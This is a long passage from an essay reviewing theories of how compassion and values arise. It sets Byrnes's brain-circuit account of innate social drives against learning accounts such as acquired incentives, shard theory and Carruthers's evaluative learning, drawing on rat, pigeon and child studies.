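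A need for company also wouldn't explain why she cares about the stone. An evening with somebody else might relieve her loneliness, much as a cloth tunnel partly satisfies an isolated mouse, but she would still want the stone to pass.

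## How an innate signal could attach to learned concepts

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a brain circuit that would make the woman mind about the kidney stone itself. He rewrote part of the account in May 2026. Any such circuit has to overcome the symbol grounding problem, his version of Turner's inaccessibility problem. The hypothalamus needs to react to learned ideas, but those ideas carry no labels it could read. For example, a man who hears that Xiu thinks he is cute might react quite differently if he heard the same about Fang, although both pieces of news involve the same kinds of words and ideas.

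### From seeing a spider to thinking of one

Fear of spiders is a simpler case. Byrnes supposes that the midbrain contains an inherited detector for something like a skittering spider. It responds to crude patterns of shape and movement, so a centipede can set it off, while a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still may not. When the detector fires, it causes physiological arousal (bodily alertness, including a faster heartbeat). But people also become nervous when somebody tells them there is a spider behind them, where the detector cannot pick it up.

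Byrnes explains this with a *short-term predictor*, a learning circuit that he places mostly in the amygdala and a few neighbouring areas. It receives activity from the cortex, which reflects what the person is currently perceiving and thinking. It sends a prediction to the hypothalamus or brainstem. It also receives a signal back about how strong the inherited reaction really was, and calculates

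error = actual reaction − predicted reaction.

The circuit then adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Suppose a child's first spider produces a reaction of 1 when the prediction was 0, and each encounter corrects a fifth of the error. The prediction rises to 0.2, then 0.36, and after ten spiders it is about 0.89. The predictor has learned which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany the reaction. As with imprinting in chicks, the genome only has to determine where the circuit's output goes.

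The prediction can also cause the reaction. If the senses supply no better evidence, the brainstem acts on the prediction and raises the heart rate. Hearing about the spider activates the learned idea of a spider, which activates the predictor, which produces the alarm.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain needs this arrangement because a hidden spider is still dangerous. If only seeing a spider triggered the punishment, people could end it by closing their eyes, and they would learn not to worry about spiders they can't see. Because the predictor can trigger the punishment by itself, believing that a spider is nearby remains unpleasant.

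The predictor will learn the wrong thing if the person is thinking about something else when the reaction comes. The detector therefore also triggers an *orienting reflex*, which turns the eyes and head towards the spider and forces attention onto it. Someone can normally imagine a singer's new dress while looking at a swamp, because parts of the visual cortex can work independently of the eyes. According to Byrnes, the reflex makes those parts match what the eyes are seeing, so the person stops imagining the dress and thinks about the spider.

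Critics have asked why a person would learn to fear only the spider. If the predictor learns from whatever is active in the cortex, the person should also come to fear the dark corner, the clothes they were wearing and whoever was standing nearby. In a discussion that Byrnes reproduces below *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he first replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so the person has little in mind except the spider. His critic then described a spider landing on an old exercise bike in a basement. The person would be looking straight at the bike but would probably not become afraid of exercise bikes.

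Byrnes accepted that his first reply did not cover this case. He now thinks the person does learn to fear the bike, but too weakly to notice. After one fright, the bike, the basement and the lighting each become slight evidence of danger. The same bike in the same basement might cause some unease because all three are present, but a different bike in a bright gym shares only one of them. Finding spiders on five different bikes over a few months would produce an obvious fear of bikes, which would weaken as the person encountered more bikes without spiders.

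This answer is plausible, but it can't fully explain selective fear. The monkeys that watched films of another monkey panicking learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers, although the panic was the same in both films. Byrnes would probably have to add that the toy snakes weakly activated an inherited detector and the flowers did not.

### Why learning has to stop during a daydream

Byrnes thinks that the brainstem can also change a predictor's *learning rate*, the fraction of the error it corrects each time. In the 2024 version, he imagined someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. Without a safeguard, the predictor would learn to produce fear at the thought of Taylor Swift. He proposed that the orienting reflex first replaces the daydream with thoughts of the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what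 they see.

Byrnes dropped this example in 2026, saying he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly, though he still believes the brain faces this problem and solves it in roughly this way. His new example is about feelings. The cortex forms concepts of bodily states from interoception, just as it forms concepts of objects from sight. A predictor that receives only these concepts and learns to predict the body's actual arousal will learn which concepts go with arousal, wherever they are in the cortex. He calls this predictor an "interoceptive concept finder".

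Now suppose the person reads a novel whose hero is in a rage. The concept of rage is active in the reader's cortex, but the reader is sitting comfortably and feels mild annoyance at most. To use invented numbers, the predictor's output might be 0.8 while the body's actual reaction is 0.1. If the predictor corrected a fifth of the error, its output would fall to

0.8 + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.8) = 0.66.

After ten such passages it would be about 0.18, and the predictor would hardly respond to the concept of rage. Setting the learning rate to zero while the reader's attention is on the hero prevents this. The predictor can still respond to the concept of rage, but it learns nothing from the mismatch with the reader's own body.

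Byrnes needs this safeguard because he argued in *Against empathy-by-default* that experience would correct any concern based only on a resemblance between self and other. He allowed that an evolved mechanism might prevent the correction, and switching off learning at the right moments would be such a mechanism. He does not know how the brain does this. The error signal might drop to zero, a chemical such as acetylcholine might control the learning rate, or activity in the cortex might be weaker when it is detached from the senses.

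### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes assumes that people inherit crude detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, voices and a human way of walking. He is confident of this because nearly all animals treat their own species differently when they mate, fight or raise young. The way the newborns followed a face-like board with their eyes is consistent with such a detector. He doubts that inherited responses to particular facial expressions explain much, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

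In the 2024 version, these detectors switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "thinking of a person". Byrnes now calls it the *social attention reflex* because he sees it as a brief event, like being startled. A short-term predictor can also trigger the reflex, so it occurs even when the other person is absent and only comes to mind.

The reflex draws the observer's attention to the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from his own body. The concepts of bodily feeling in his cortex then no longer have to match what his body is doing, so they settle into whatever state best fits his other thoughts at that moment. If an employee is looking at his boss, Zoe, who is pacing and snapping at people, the concept that fits is stress. The concept finder responds to that concept exactly as it would if he were stressed himself. But while the reflex is active,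 a gate in the hypothalamus or brainstem is open, and the signal that passes through it counts as information about Zoe.

Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he compares it to how seeing a chair involuntarily brings the concept of a chair to mind. It is much briefer than what people usually mean by empathy, and it can lead to cruelty as easily as to kindness. He thinks ordinary empathy occurs when the predictor's signal is strong and long enough that the brainstem follows it, and the employee really begins to feel stressed.

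The employee must also distinguish Zoe's stress from the stress she causes him. In the 2024 version, a second predictor does this, using sights and sounds instead of bodily concepts. The concept finder responds to how Zoe seems to feel. If she is a tyrant, the second predictor learns that he gets tense when she approaches, and it predicts that tension even when she is in a good mood.

On this account, inherited social reactions can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, an observer may picture it from her side of the room, but the observer's hypothalamus has signals for things like pain, arousal and body temperature, not for saxophones. An innate dislike of hypocrisy would therefore have to depend on the feelings that people associate with hypocrites.

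One reader doubted that thinking "she is happy" is enough like being happy for the mechanism to work, and added that if it were, people could make themselves happy by imagining that everyone else was. Byrnes answered that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling, and that the same is true of feelings. He also pointed out that someone who knows Sally is miserable can't just decide to believe she is happy, though people do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs. He thought that wishing to believe Sally was happy would not activate the circuit in the same way as believing it, but he declined to explain why in public, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his reply.

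The lapse of attention to one's own body is harder to accept. Byrnes says that people rarely notice such brief gaps, and cites change blindness, in which viewers miss large changes to a scene. This is a good reason not to reject the lapse just because nobody feels it happen. But it also means that introspection cannot confirm the lapse, so testing this step, the most important in the theory, requires brain recordings.

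### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

A signal that someone else seems to be suffering isn't enough to make a person care, so Byrnes adds a setting in the hypothalamus that ranges from friend to enemy. On the friend side, another person's apparent pleasure produces a positive reward and their displeasure a negative one. On the enemy side, the signs reverse, so the other person's misery feels good. Byrnes calls this arrangement the *compassion / spite circuit*.

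Arousal determines how strong the reward is. A man may think of both his neighbour and his boss as friends, but he is more tense around his boss, so her displeasure affects him more.

Byrnes has not worked out what moves the setting towards friend or enemy. He guesses that it depends partly on whether good things happen when the other person is around, so somebody who provides food when one is hungry would gradually come to count as a friend. Whom a person cares about would therefore be largely learned, while the reactions to a friend's pain and an enemy's pain would be innate. He expects the setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as those for hunger and fullness do.

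The evidence from rodents is suggestive at best. The Transmitter's *From friend to foe* describes recordings from mice after another mouse became aggressive towards them. Threat-responsive neurons in the amygdala responded more strongly to the aggressor, and more neurons of one type responded in the nucleus accumbens. Byrnes places his predictors in these two regions, among others, but learning to avoid an aggressor is different from enjoying its pain. He also cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only if they were on friendly terms with them, but he admits that a simpler mechanism might explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a contented rat. He found no clear evidence on whether rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike.

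He guesses that the social attention reflex is in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus that contains the isolation neurons. UCLA Health's *Study mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that this area is involved in comforting other adults as well as caring for young. That makes it a sensible place to look, but the area contains so many kinds of cell that the finding doesn't favour his circuit over others.

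The circuit also produces a wish to be liked, without any extra parts. When Zoe looks her employee in the eye, the reflex fires and his arousal jumps. She is almost certainly thinking about him at that moment, so the circuit is especially active when her feelings are likely to be about him. Over time, he learns to want her to be pleased with him in particular. Byrnes now thinks this wish depends on how much seems to be at stake, rather than on liking the other person, as he once thought. That would explain why people want approval even from a boss they only mildly like.

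Even if one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, Byrnes argues that a person can have more of one than the other, depending on what usually triggers the circuit. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to a face in the corner of her eye but reacts reliably when someone looks straight at her. Most of her rewards will come when other people are thinking about her, so she will care more about being liked. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal is generally low, will tend to want status more than they feel compassion. He hasn't checked this prediction and doesn't regard it as a strong one.

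### The telephone call, step by step

The whole sequence can be followed in the case of the woman and her friend.

1. Long before the call, the woman has often been in pain and paid attention to it. One of her predictors has learned that her concept of pain goes with the brainstem's signal for displeasure.
2. She answers the telephone, and an inherited detector responds to a human voice. This sets off the social attention reflex. She recognizes her friend, who matters to her, and her arousal rises.
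3. Her attention goes to what her friend is saying. The words activate things she has learned, including what a kidney stone is and how much it hurts.
4. For a fraction of a second, her attention leaves her own body, which is perfectly comfortable. Her concept of pain can now become active because it fits her thoughts about her friend.
5. The predictor responds to the concept of pain and signals displeasure. Its learning rate is zero, so it does not learn from her own comfort that the signal was mistaken.
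6. Because the reflex is active, the gate is open and the signal counts as her friend's displeasure. The setting is on the friend side and her arousal is high, so the brainstem produces a strong negative reward.
7. The thought of her friend in pain now seems bad, and the thought of the pain stopping seems good. She starts to look for ways to help, and offers to drive her friend to hospital.
8. In the evening, a text message arrives to say that the pain is back. There is no voice this time, but a predictor has learned to set off the reflex at the mere thought of her friend, and the sequence repeats.

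If the caller had been a rival she hated, the first five steps could have been the same, but the reward in the sixth would have been positive.

This fills the gap in Kulveit's account, which did not explain why a friend's pain causes any reaction in the woman's own body. It also explains how she can want something for her friend's sake even though the reward occurs in her own brain. The reward trains her desires, and she comes to want her friend's pain to stop.

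### Sympathy, approval and norms

Byrnes (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups by whether the other person counts as a friend and whether they are thinking about the person receiving the reward.

| | The other person is thinking about oneself | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward | Sympathy reward |
| Enemy | Provocation reward | Schadenfreude reward |

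The four names describe different occasions on which a single circuit is active. *Sympathy reward* makes people want their friends to be happy. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several ways to escape the unpleasant feeling it produces when someone suffers, without helping them. A person can look away, concentrate on a deformity instead of the face so that the sufferer no longer registers as a person, see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or decide that they are really fine. Because these all bring relief, the drive behind compassion can also encourage people to dehumanize those who suffer.

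Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that love and other social drives contribute, and that people enjoy imagining how compassionate they look. If he is right, the circuit may explain why the woman feels bad about the kidney stone, but something else has to explain why she stays on the phone.

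*Approval reward* makes people want their friends, and other people who seem important, to think well of them. Byrnes uses it to explain why people follow norms. If a girl's friends admire honesty, she finds it rewarding when they see her being honest. She also gets a weaker reward from imagining that they can see her, because a predictor can activate the circuit when nobody is present. The same mechanism would apply if her friends admired ruthlessness or baggy jeans instead. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, as we would expect if they adopt the norms of people whose approval matters to them.

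An innate drive of this kind could explain why every society has norms even though particular norms vary so much. A Brahmin child could come to think it wrong for a son to cut his hair after his father's death just by caring what his family thought of him and discovering that they found such a haircut shocking. He would not have to inherit a concern about that specific act.

The same drive might explain why people feel guilty about things nobody will ever find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider cannot get out does not immediately stop the anxiety. But his theory seems to imply that the guilt should weaken if someone keeps breaking a rule and nobody ever reacts, while a concern for honesty for its own sake would not have to weaken.

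Approval is a weaker explanation for why people punish others for breaking norms. A reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that one values honesty, so approval could not have started the practice. Byrnes answered that anger can begin with an ordinary conflict of interest. For example, two sisters have to share a meal, but one wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Each makes the other's evening worse, begins to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and anger at a liar can then show others that one dislikes lying. The reader found this plausible but asked how people switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, which Byrnes has yet to work out.

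### How firm the parts are, and what could refute them

Byrnes is most confident about the inherited detectors, including those for people, and about short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about his explanations of the control of attention and learning rates and of how the brain reads out other people's feelings. He considers the compassion / spite circuit and his other examples of social instincts much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

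The more certain parts of Byrnes's account do not settle the dispute over innate values. Someone who thinks people learn to be compassionate could accept every detector and predictor in it. The account is nativist about compassion because of the gate and the rule that turns a friend's suffering into something bad and an enemy's into something good, and both are among the less certain parts.

Some cases don't seem to fit the rule. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader mentioned the envy people feel when a friend wins an award, and compassion for a wounded enemy. The reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 63 per cent of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replied that envy is frustrated craving, which needs no social circuit, and that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within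 a second or two. The reader felt that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as he went along. Byrnes acknowledged the danger and said that much of his reply was early brainstorming. The danger is serious because if the friend-or-enemy setting can change whenever someone behaves unexpectedly, no pattern of kindness and cruelty can count against the theory. Researchers would need to measure the setting independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

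The reader proposed recording people's cheek and brow muscles while they think alternately about one person's admirable and blameworthy qualities. If the friend and enemy responses inhibit each other, the two muscle groups should rarely be active together. Byrnes doubted that this would prove much, because participants might be thinking about something else, and two expressions might follow each other too quickly to tell apart. He was equally doubtful about a test of stage fright. He could say that eye contact causes fear if frightened performers looked more at the audience's eyes, or that they were avoiding eye contact if they looked less. He also said that he rarely has two plausible hypotheses to test against each other.

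Heyes's theory that emotional contagion comes from ordinary association is a possible rival to Byrnes's theory, at least for the reaction to another's distress. But her evidence from rodents does not distinguish between the two. Byrnes would also expect rodents to freeze at another animal's shock only after being shocked themselves, since a predictor has to learn from the animal's own pain before it can respond to another's.

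A better test would be to let a rat that has had shocks watch a companion in distress many times while remaining safe itself. If the rat's reaction is an ordinary learned association, it should fade, because the companion's distress no longer predicts pain for the rat. If Byrnes is right that learning stops at such moments, the reaction should last much longer than other learned fears do without further shocks. The experimenter would have to check that the rat was still paying attention and that its general arousal had not fallen. If researchers could find the predictor and keep it learning while the rat watched, the reaction should disappear quickly.

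In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests looking for the social attention reflex by locating an inherited detector for other members of the species, such as one for faces, then tracing its connections and studying each group of cells they reach. He also hopes for a complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain, which he expects within years. If silencing one of the groups connected to the detector abolished a rat's reaction to a companion's pain but not to its own, that would support his account. Testing all of these groups and finding none that affected the rat's attention to its own body would count heavily against it.

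The rule about friends and enemies needs a separate test. If the friend-or-enemy setting consists of two groups of neurons, activating the "enemy" group should make a rat work to prolong a companion's distress, such as by pressing a lever that keeps the companion trapped. If the rat only attacked its companion or stopped helping it, that would show that the neurons trigger aggression or indifference, and there would still be no evidence for innate spite.

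## How learning alone could produce values

Byrnes's rule about friends and enemies would be unnecessary if ordinary learning could make a friend's welfare matter for its own sake. Learning can make it matter as a means, since a child whose mother feeds her has a reason to want her mother to stay well. The harder task for a learning theorist is to show that a neutral outcome can become an end, so that people go on wanting it when it no longer leads to anything else they want. Rigoli calls such an outcome an *acquired incentive* and reviews the literature for evidence that acquired incentives exist.

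### From a signal for food to an end

The simplest evidence comes from *conditioned reinforcement*. Experimenters repeatedly show a hungry rat a light just before it gets food. They then give it a lever that switches on the light but never delivers food, and the rat presses the lever again and again. This does not yet show that the rat values the light for its own sake, because it may be pressing the lever in the hope of getting food.

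Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*, found a way to tell the difference. As Rigoli describes the experiment, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats stop wanting the sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed it, although they should have stopped caring about the cue if they had valued it only as a step towards sugar.

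Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the test with flavoured pellets. One group of rats received injections that made them ill just after eating the pellets, and a comparison group received the same injections and pellets on different days. Both groups worked harder for the cue that had signalled pellets than for a control cue, and devaluing the pellets this way made no reliable difference.

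Rats seem to carry their aversion to the sickening pellets into the testing box, even though they ate those pellets in their home cages. They are therefore unlikely to keep working for an ordinary cue because they still expect good pellets in the box, and their behaviour needs another explanation. The evidence comes from a cue that signalled which flavour was coming but had little value of its own. Researchers in the same laboratory created it using two flavours that rats liked equally. For example, after a light had come to signal grape pellets, they presented it together with a new sound and delivered banana pellets instead. The pellets were as good as the rats expected and only the flavour was new, so the rats learned that the sound signalled banana without coming to value the sound itself. They still worked for the sound, presumably because it made them think of banana pellets. In a related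 experiment, rats stopped working for a cue of this kind once the pellets were devalued, which suggests that the aversion did affect their behaviour in the testing box.

The same cue can evidently be a means, an end or both, so it's risky to infer from someone's efforts alone that they want a thing for its own sake. Burke and colleagues also found that damage to the amygdala abolished conditioned reinforcement. This doesn't favour learning accounts over Byrnes's, since he places most of his short-term predictors in the amygdala.

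Rigoli describes the learning with a standard formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V(next) = V + α(R − V).

V is the value stored in the cue, R is the value of what follows it, and α is the learning rate. This rule uses the same kind of error correction that Byrnes attributes to his predictors, and it can lower a cue's value as well as raise it. If α is 0.2 and a cue with a value of 0.89 appears ten times with nothing after it, its value falls to about 0.10.

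That fall makes lasting values harder to explain. Rats gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with anything good, which psychologists call *extinction*. However, the value may not be gone. A response that has disappeared in one experimental chamber often returns in a different one, or after some time. Carruthers concludes that the animal keeps the original value and learns that the cue is worthless here and now. Rigoli is more cautious, because researchers have mostly observed these recoveries in automatic responses to a cue, not in animals working to obtain one. He also cites studies in which people formed their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely kept them. Either human values resist extinction better than a rat's liking for a light, or adult life keeps reinforcing them.

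Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to treat a mere signal as an end because this saves computation. A chess player cannot trace every move through to checkmate, and hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. If an outcome nearly always leads to food, an animal that just pursues that outcome can plan far less. But it will sometimes pursue the outcome when no food will follow.

### How far value can travel

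Most adult values are only distantly related to food and pain, so an acquired incentive must be able to give value to other things. In experiments that Robert Rescorla reported in 1980, animals learned that one cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the cue, with no food in this second stage. They began to respond to the tone too. After the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the first cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli takes this to mean that the further value moves from its source, the less it depends on that source. But responding to a tone is different from working to hear it, and nobody has yet run Parkinson's test on a cue that got its value from another cue.

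Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) found in *Preconditioned cues have no value* that the order of learning affects whether a cue gains value. They played rats sound A followed by sound B 12 times. Fifteen rats had already learned that B signalled sugar pellets, and they later pressed a lever to hear A. Another 22 rats learned this about B only after hearing the two sounds paired. They would not work to hear A, although they looked for food when it played and so evidently understood that it led to sugar.

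Learning that something leads to reward is therefore not enough to make an animal value it for its own sake, at least for rats in this procedure. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that a cue must be paired with something that already has value. If so, every chain of acquired incentives must begin with something the animal did not have to learn to value.

A signal that something won't happen can also become good or bad. Rats prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming, and in one study pigeons avoided a signal that no food was coming. A learning theorist could use the pigeon result to explain the woman's response to the telephone call about the kidney stone. For years, her friend's company has brought her meals, jokes and comfort, which stopped whenever the friend was ill or miserable. Signs of the friend's distress have therefore predicted the loss of good things, and should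 gradually become bad in themselves. The woman would then want the pain to end even if she had no plans to see her friend that week.

This explanation needs no special circuit for compassion, but it goes well beyond the evidence from pigeons. It also shares a weakness with Byrnes's sympathy reward. A woman who finds her friend's distress unpleasant could relieve her own discomfort by hanging up.

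Abstract values are even harder to explain. Conditioned reinforcement usually involves lights and sounds, whereas people care about being generous or humble. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents, and who comes to like each of these activities. Their brain might then infer that the activities all show respect for tradition, and begin to value that respect in new situations. Rigoli presents this as speculation, and nobody has tested it. The idea avoids Turner's problem of inaccessibility, because the genome doesn't have to locate the concept of tradition.

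### Taking over other people's aims

People learn a lot about what to want by watching one another. In a 1963 study, Albert Bandura and his colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who saw no film, while those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. This is *vicarious learning*, but it need not involve new values. The children may just have learned that hitting the doll was a way to get something they already wanted.

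A 1976 study comes closer to showing that people can learn to value something for its own sake by watching others. Children saw other children receive a reward after a visual cue, and later worked to produce the cue even when no reward followed. But the experimenter did not devalue the reward, so the children may still have been hoping for it.

Children also copy people who gain nothing from what they do. In an earlier experiment by Bandura's group, nobody rewarded or punished the person who attacked the doll, but the children who watched still became more aggressive. Some psychologists attribute such copying to an automatic tendency to reproduce movements, and others to a wish to bond with the person being copied. Rigoli doubts that these explanations cover every case, since children sometimes pursue the same result by different movements, and do so when they are alone. He proposes that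 people also infer what someone else is trying to achieve and begin to want it themselves, which he calls *imitative incentive learning*. Unlike conditioned reinforcement, it would not require the new aim to occur together with anything the observer already values.

The best evidence he found is a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned a plastic disc. The discs did not improve their performance, so the discs apparently had no value to them at first. The children then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to earn them. When the first group later did a different task, the discs improved their performance.

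Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end, because the children had never seen it lead to anything else they wanted. This may not follow. A child who sees an adult hand discs to other children could take them as a sign of approval, or could dislike being left out. Such a child would want the disc as a means to an innate social reward. A stronger experiment would let children find out that the adult did not care who had the discs, and then test whether the children still worked for discs in private.

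Rats seem to be much more limited. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats watched an experienced rat respond to a light that signalled food. Watching changed how they behaved when their own training began, but it did not by itself teach them to associate the light with food. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports something closer to shared reward. A rat that already knows one cue signals a pellet normally learns little about a second cue presented with it, because the second cue adds no information. But these rats did learn about the second cue when it signalled that a partner would get a pellet too, though not when the partner was absent.

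The watching rat apparently found some extra value in its partner getting a pellet. The experiment does not show why. Rats may inherit a liking for a companion's good fortune, or they may have learned as pups that food for a littermate often meant food for themselves.

### Shard theory

Rigoli's review is mainly about how an outcome becomes valuable. Shard theory is about how reward changes the thoughts that lead up to an outcome. The podcast AXRP (2023), which interviewed Quintin Pope about the theory, describes it as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The central idea is *credit assignment*, the process by which a learner settles which of its recent thoughts and actions to strengthen after a reward. The friendship example that CHAI summarizes works roughly like this:

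1. A boy decides to visit a friend and tells her a joke. She smiles, and his brain's reward circuitry responds.
2. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as "I'll go and see her" and "I'll tell her the one about the parrot".
3. The strengthening generalizes. Similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations, including with jokes he has never told.
4. After many such occasions, he has a *friendship shard*, a learned influence on his decisions that becomes active when his friend is present or comes to mind.
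5. When he is making plans, the shard favours those that resemble what led to reward before. Other shards may favour different plans. If a shard for fruit juice is also active, he may suggest that they go and get some together.

Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for how strongly each one affects the decision. They stress that a shard depends on context. The boy may be considerate with his friends and ruthless at football, because different situations activate different shards.

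The theory also offers an explanation of why people do not simply chase reward. Suppose someone offers the boy a drug that would stimulate his reward circuitry directly. His friendship shard formed around visits and jokes with his friend, so it would not push him towards a plan that leaves her out. He can turn down the drug because he cares about her, even though he came to care through reward. Byrnes would mostly agree, as he also distinguishes the reward that trains a desire from the thing desired.

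It is hard to say what the boy ends up caring about. If smiles trigger the reward, credit assignment will strengthen anything that produces smiles, including flattery and hiding bad news. One critic of the theory similarly argued that feedback from other people can reward a child for seeming kind as well as for being kind. Pope and Turner could answer that deceiving friends usually fails in the end, and that the child's earliest successes mostly come from pleasing people. This is plausible for a child among observant adults, but less so for a skilled liar, who should, if the theory is right, come to care about smiles and not about the people smiling.

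Critics have also complained that the theory is imprecise. One reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether the number changes and whether neurons can move between shards. Without answers, it is hard to tell a shard from an ordinary habit or preference. Miller's objection from heritability, by contrast, does not refute the theory.

Another problem concerns the reward signal, which many neuroscientists identify with bursts of dopamine. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers paired such a burst with a neutral cue in rats. The rats would not later work for that cue, though they did work for one that had come before real food. If a burst of dopamine simply gave value to whatever preceded it, they should have worked for both. The result suggests that "reward strengthens what came before" is too simple. This is a problem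 for shard theory but doesn't refute it, because the theory concerns thoughts and actions more than cues. It is also a problem for Byrnes, who thinks an idea comes to seem good when it is active just before a reward.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, accepts that its emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out "top-down" influences, by which general beliefs affect what a person values in many situations at once. For example, a man who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may lose his taste for beef, chicken and pork together, without a separate bad experience of each.

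### Liking what one believes to be good

Such influences are central to Carruthers's account. He proposes that humans have an innate system through which people's beliefs about what is good directly change what they feel and, eventually, what they value. He calls this *evaluative learning*. A child who hears that a food is good, or sees everyone choosing it, would begin to like it before any reward followed.

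His main evidence is the placebo effect. A sugar pill can relieve pain, depression and anxiety because the patient expects it to. Patients report feeling better, and brain scans also show changes in the networks that deal with reward and punishment. In a 2022 study of chronic back pain with no known physical cause, some patients learned to think of their pain as a false alarm produced by the brain. Their pain fell much more than that of patients who knowingly received a placebo or continued their usual treatment, and the benefit was still large a year later. Expectations also affect how pleasant things seem. People enjoy a wine more if they believe it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour.

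Carruthers also relies on the *choice effect*. When people have to choose between two things they like equally, they afterwards like the chosen one more, the rejected one less, or both. One study still detected the change three years later. The effect also occurs in people with severe amnesia, who forget within minutes that they chose anything, which counts against the obvious explanation that people justify their choices to themselves. It also occurs when experimenters trick people into thinking they made a choice, and when people choose without seeing the options. Even children in their second year show it.

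Carruthers suggests that people interpret their own behaviour much as they interpret other people's. If somebody takes the red cup and leaves the blue one, an observer concludes that the red cup is probably better. A toddler who has just taken the red cup may draw the same conclusion from her own action, and the belief then makes her like the cup more. He admits that this explanation is untested.

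These findings show convincingly that beliefs can alter how good or bad something feels. They are weaker evidence that beliefs create new ends, because people already found pain bad and wine pleasant before their expectations changed the experience, and the choice effect begins with two things that people already rate. The closest evidence for new ends comes from a study in which children heard that an imaginary group called Squarefaces was good and another called Thinfaces was bad. The children showed matching attitudes on an implicit test, whereas repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect. That result favours Carruthers's account over conditioned reinforcement, but it does not show that any child would make a sacrifice to help a Squareface.

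Rigoli doubts that instructions are a separate way of acquiring ends. Someone who seeks a thing because others have told them to may just want approval. If the thing does become an end, that may be because it has become associated with approval, or because the person has adopted the aim of whoever gave the instruction. The devaluation test could help show whether it has become an end. Experimenters could tell children that collecting blue stones is good, later let them learn that the speaker was joking and that nobody cares about blue stones, and see whether they keep collecting them.

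Carruthers thinks evaluative learning matters most for norms. He endorses the idea of an innate *norm psychology*, a capacity to identify the rules of one's group, remember them and apply them in the right situations, together with a motive to obey them and to punish people who do not. The rules themselves are learned. He argues that evolution would have favoured people who valued the rules for their own sake, because others can often detect merely strategic obedience, and because people who obey only when it benefits them will give in to temptation more often. Past hunter-gatherers could be punished with ridicule, the loss of partners or exile.

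Evaluative learning supplies part of the mechanism. Learning that one must do something means coming to believe that not doing it would be bad, and this belief then makes breaking the rule feel bad. People can learn harmful norms, such as child sacrifice, this way as easily as useful ones. It is less clear how evaluative learning produces the motive to punish. If we include that motive in the definition of norm psychology, we describe what the capacity does but don't identify a circuit or explain what activates it.

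### What the learner has to inherit

None of these accounts starts from nothing. Even an explanation that leaves every particular value to experience needs something to make experience count.

| Account | What experience supplies | What the person has to inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned reinforcement | The signals that become ends | Innate incentives such as food and pain, and a way of storing value in a signal |
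| Imitative incentive learning | The aims of other people | An ability to infer aims, and a tendency to adopt them |
| Shard theory | The thoughts that reward strengthens, and their contexts | Reward circuitry that responds to a smile or to something associated with it, and credit assignment |
| Evaluative learning | Beliefs about what is good | A strong influence of such beliefs on feelings |
| Norm psychology | The rules of the group | A capacity to recognize rules, and motives to obey and enforce them |

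Accounts of social learning usually also have to assume that other individuals are worth attending to. *Social learning through associative processes* models a young gull that learns to raid a food truck for chips. It goes to the truck because other gulls are there, and everything it learns afterwards depends on that initial attraction. Carruthers similarly assumes that people are inclined to copy the majority and those with prestige. He thinks the prestige bias is innate because people apply it so indiscriminately, for example by wearing what a famous athlete wears.

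Whether a theory is a rival to nativism depends on how much the theorist puts in the right-hand column. *Cultural Incentive Learning*, which applies an account like Rigoli's to the values of whole cultures, counts social motives among the innate incentives. Rigoli does the same, so his theory does not have to explain how the wish to help is learned. He is less certain about curiosity. A toy may be attractive only while it is new, so he allows that its value might be learned rather than innate.

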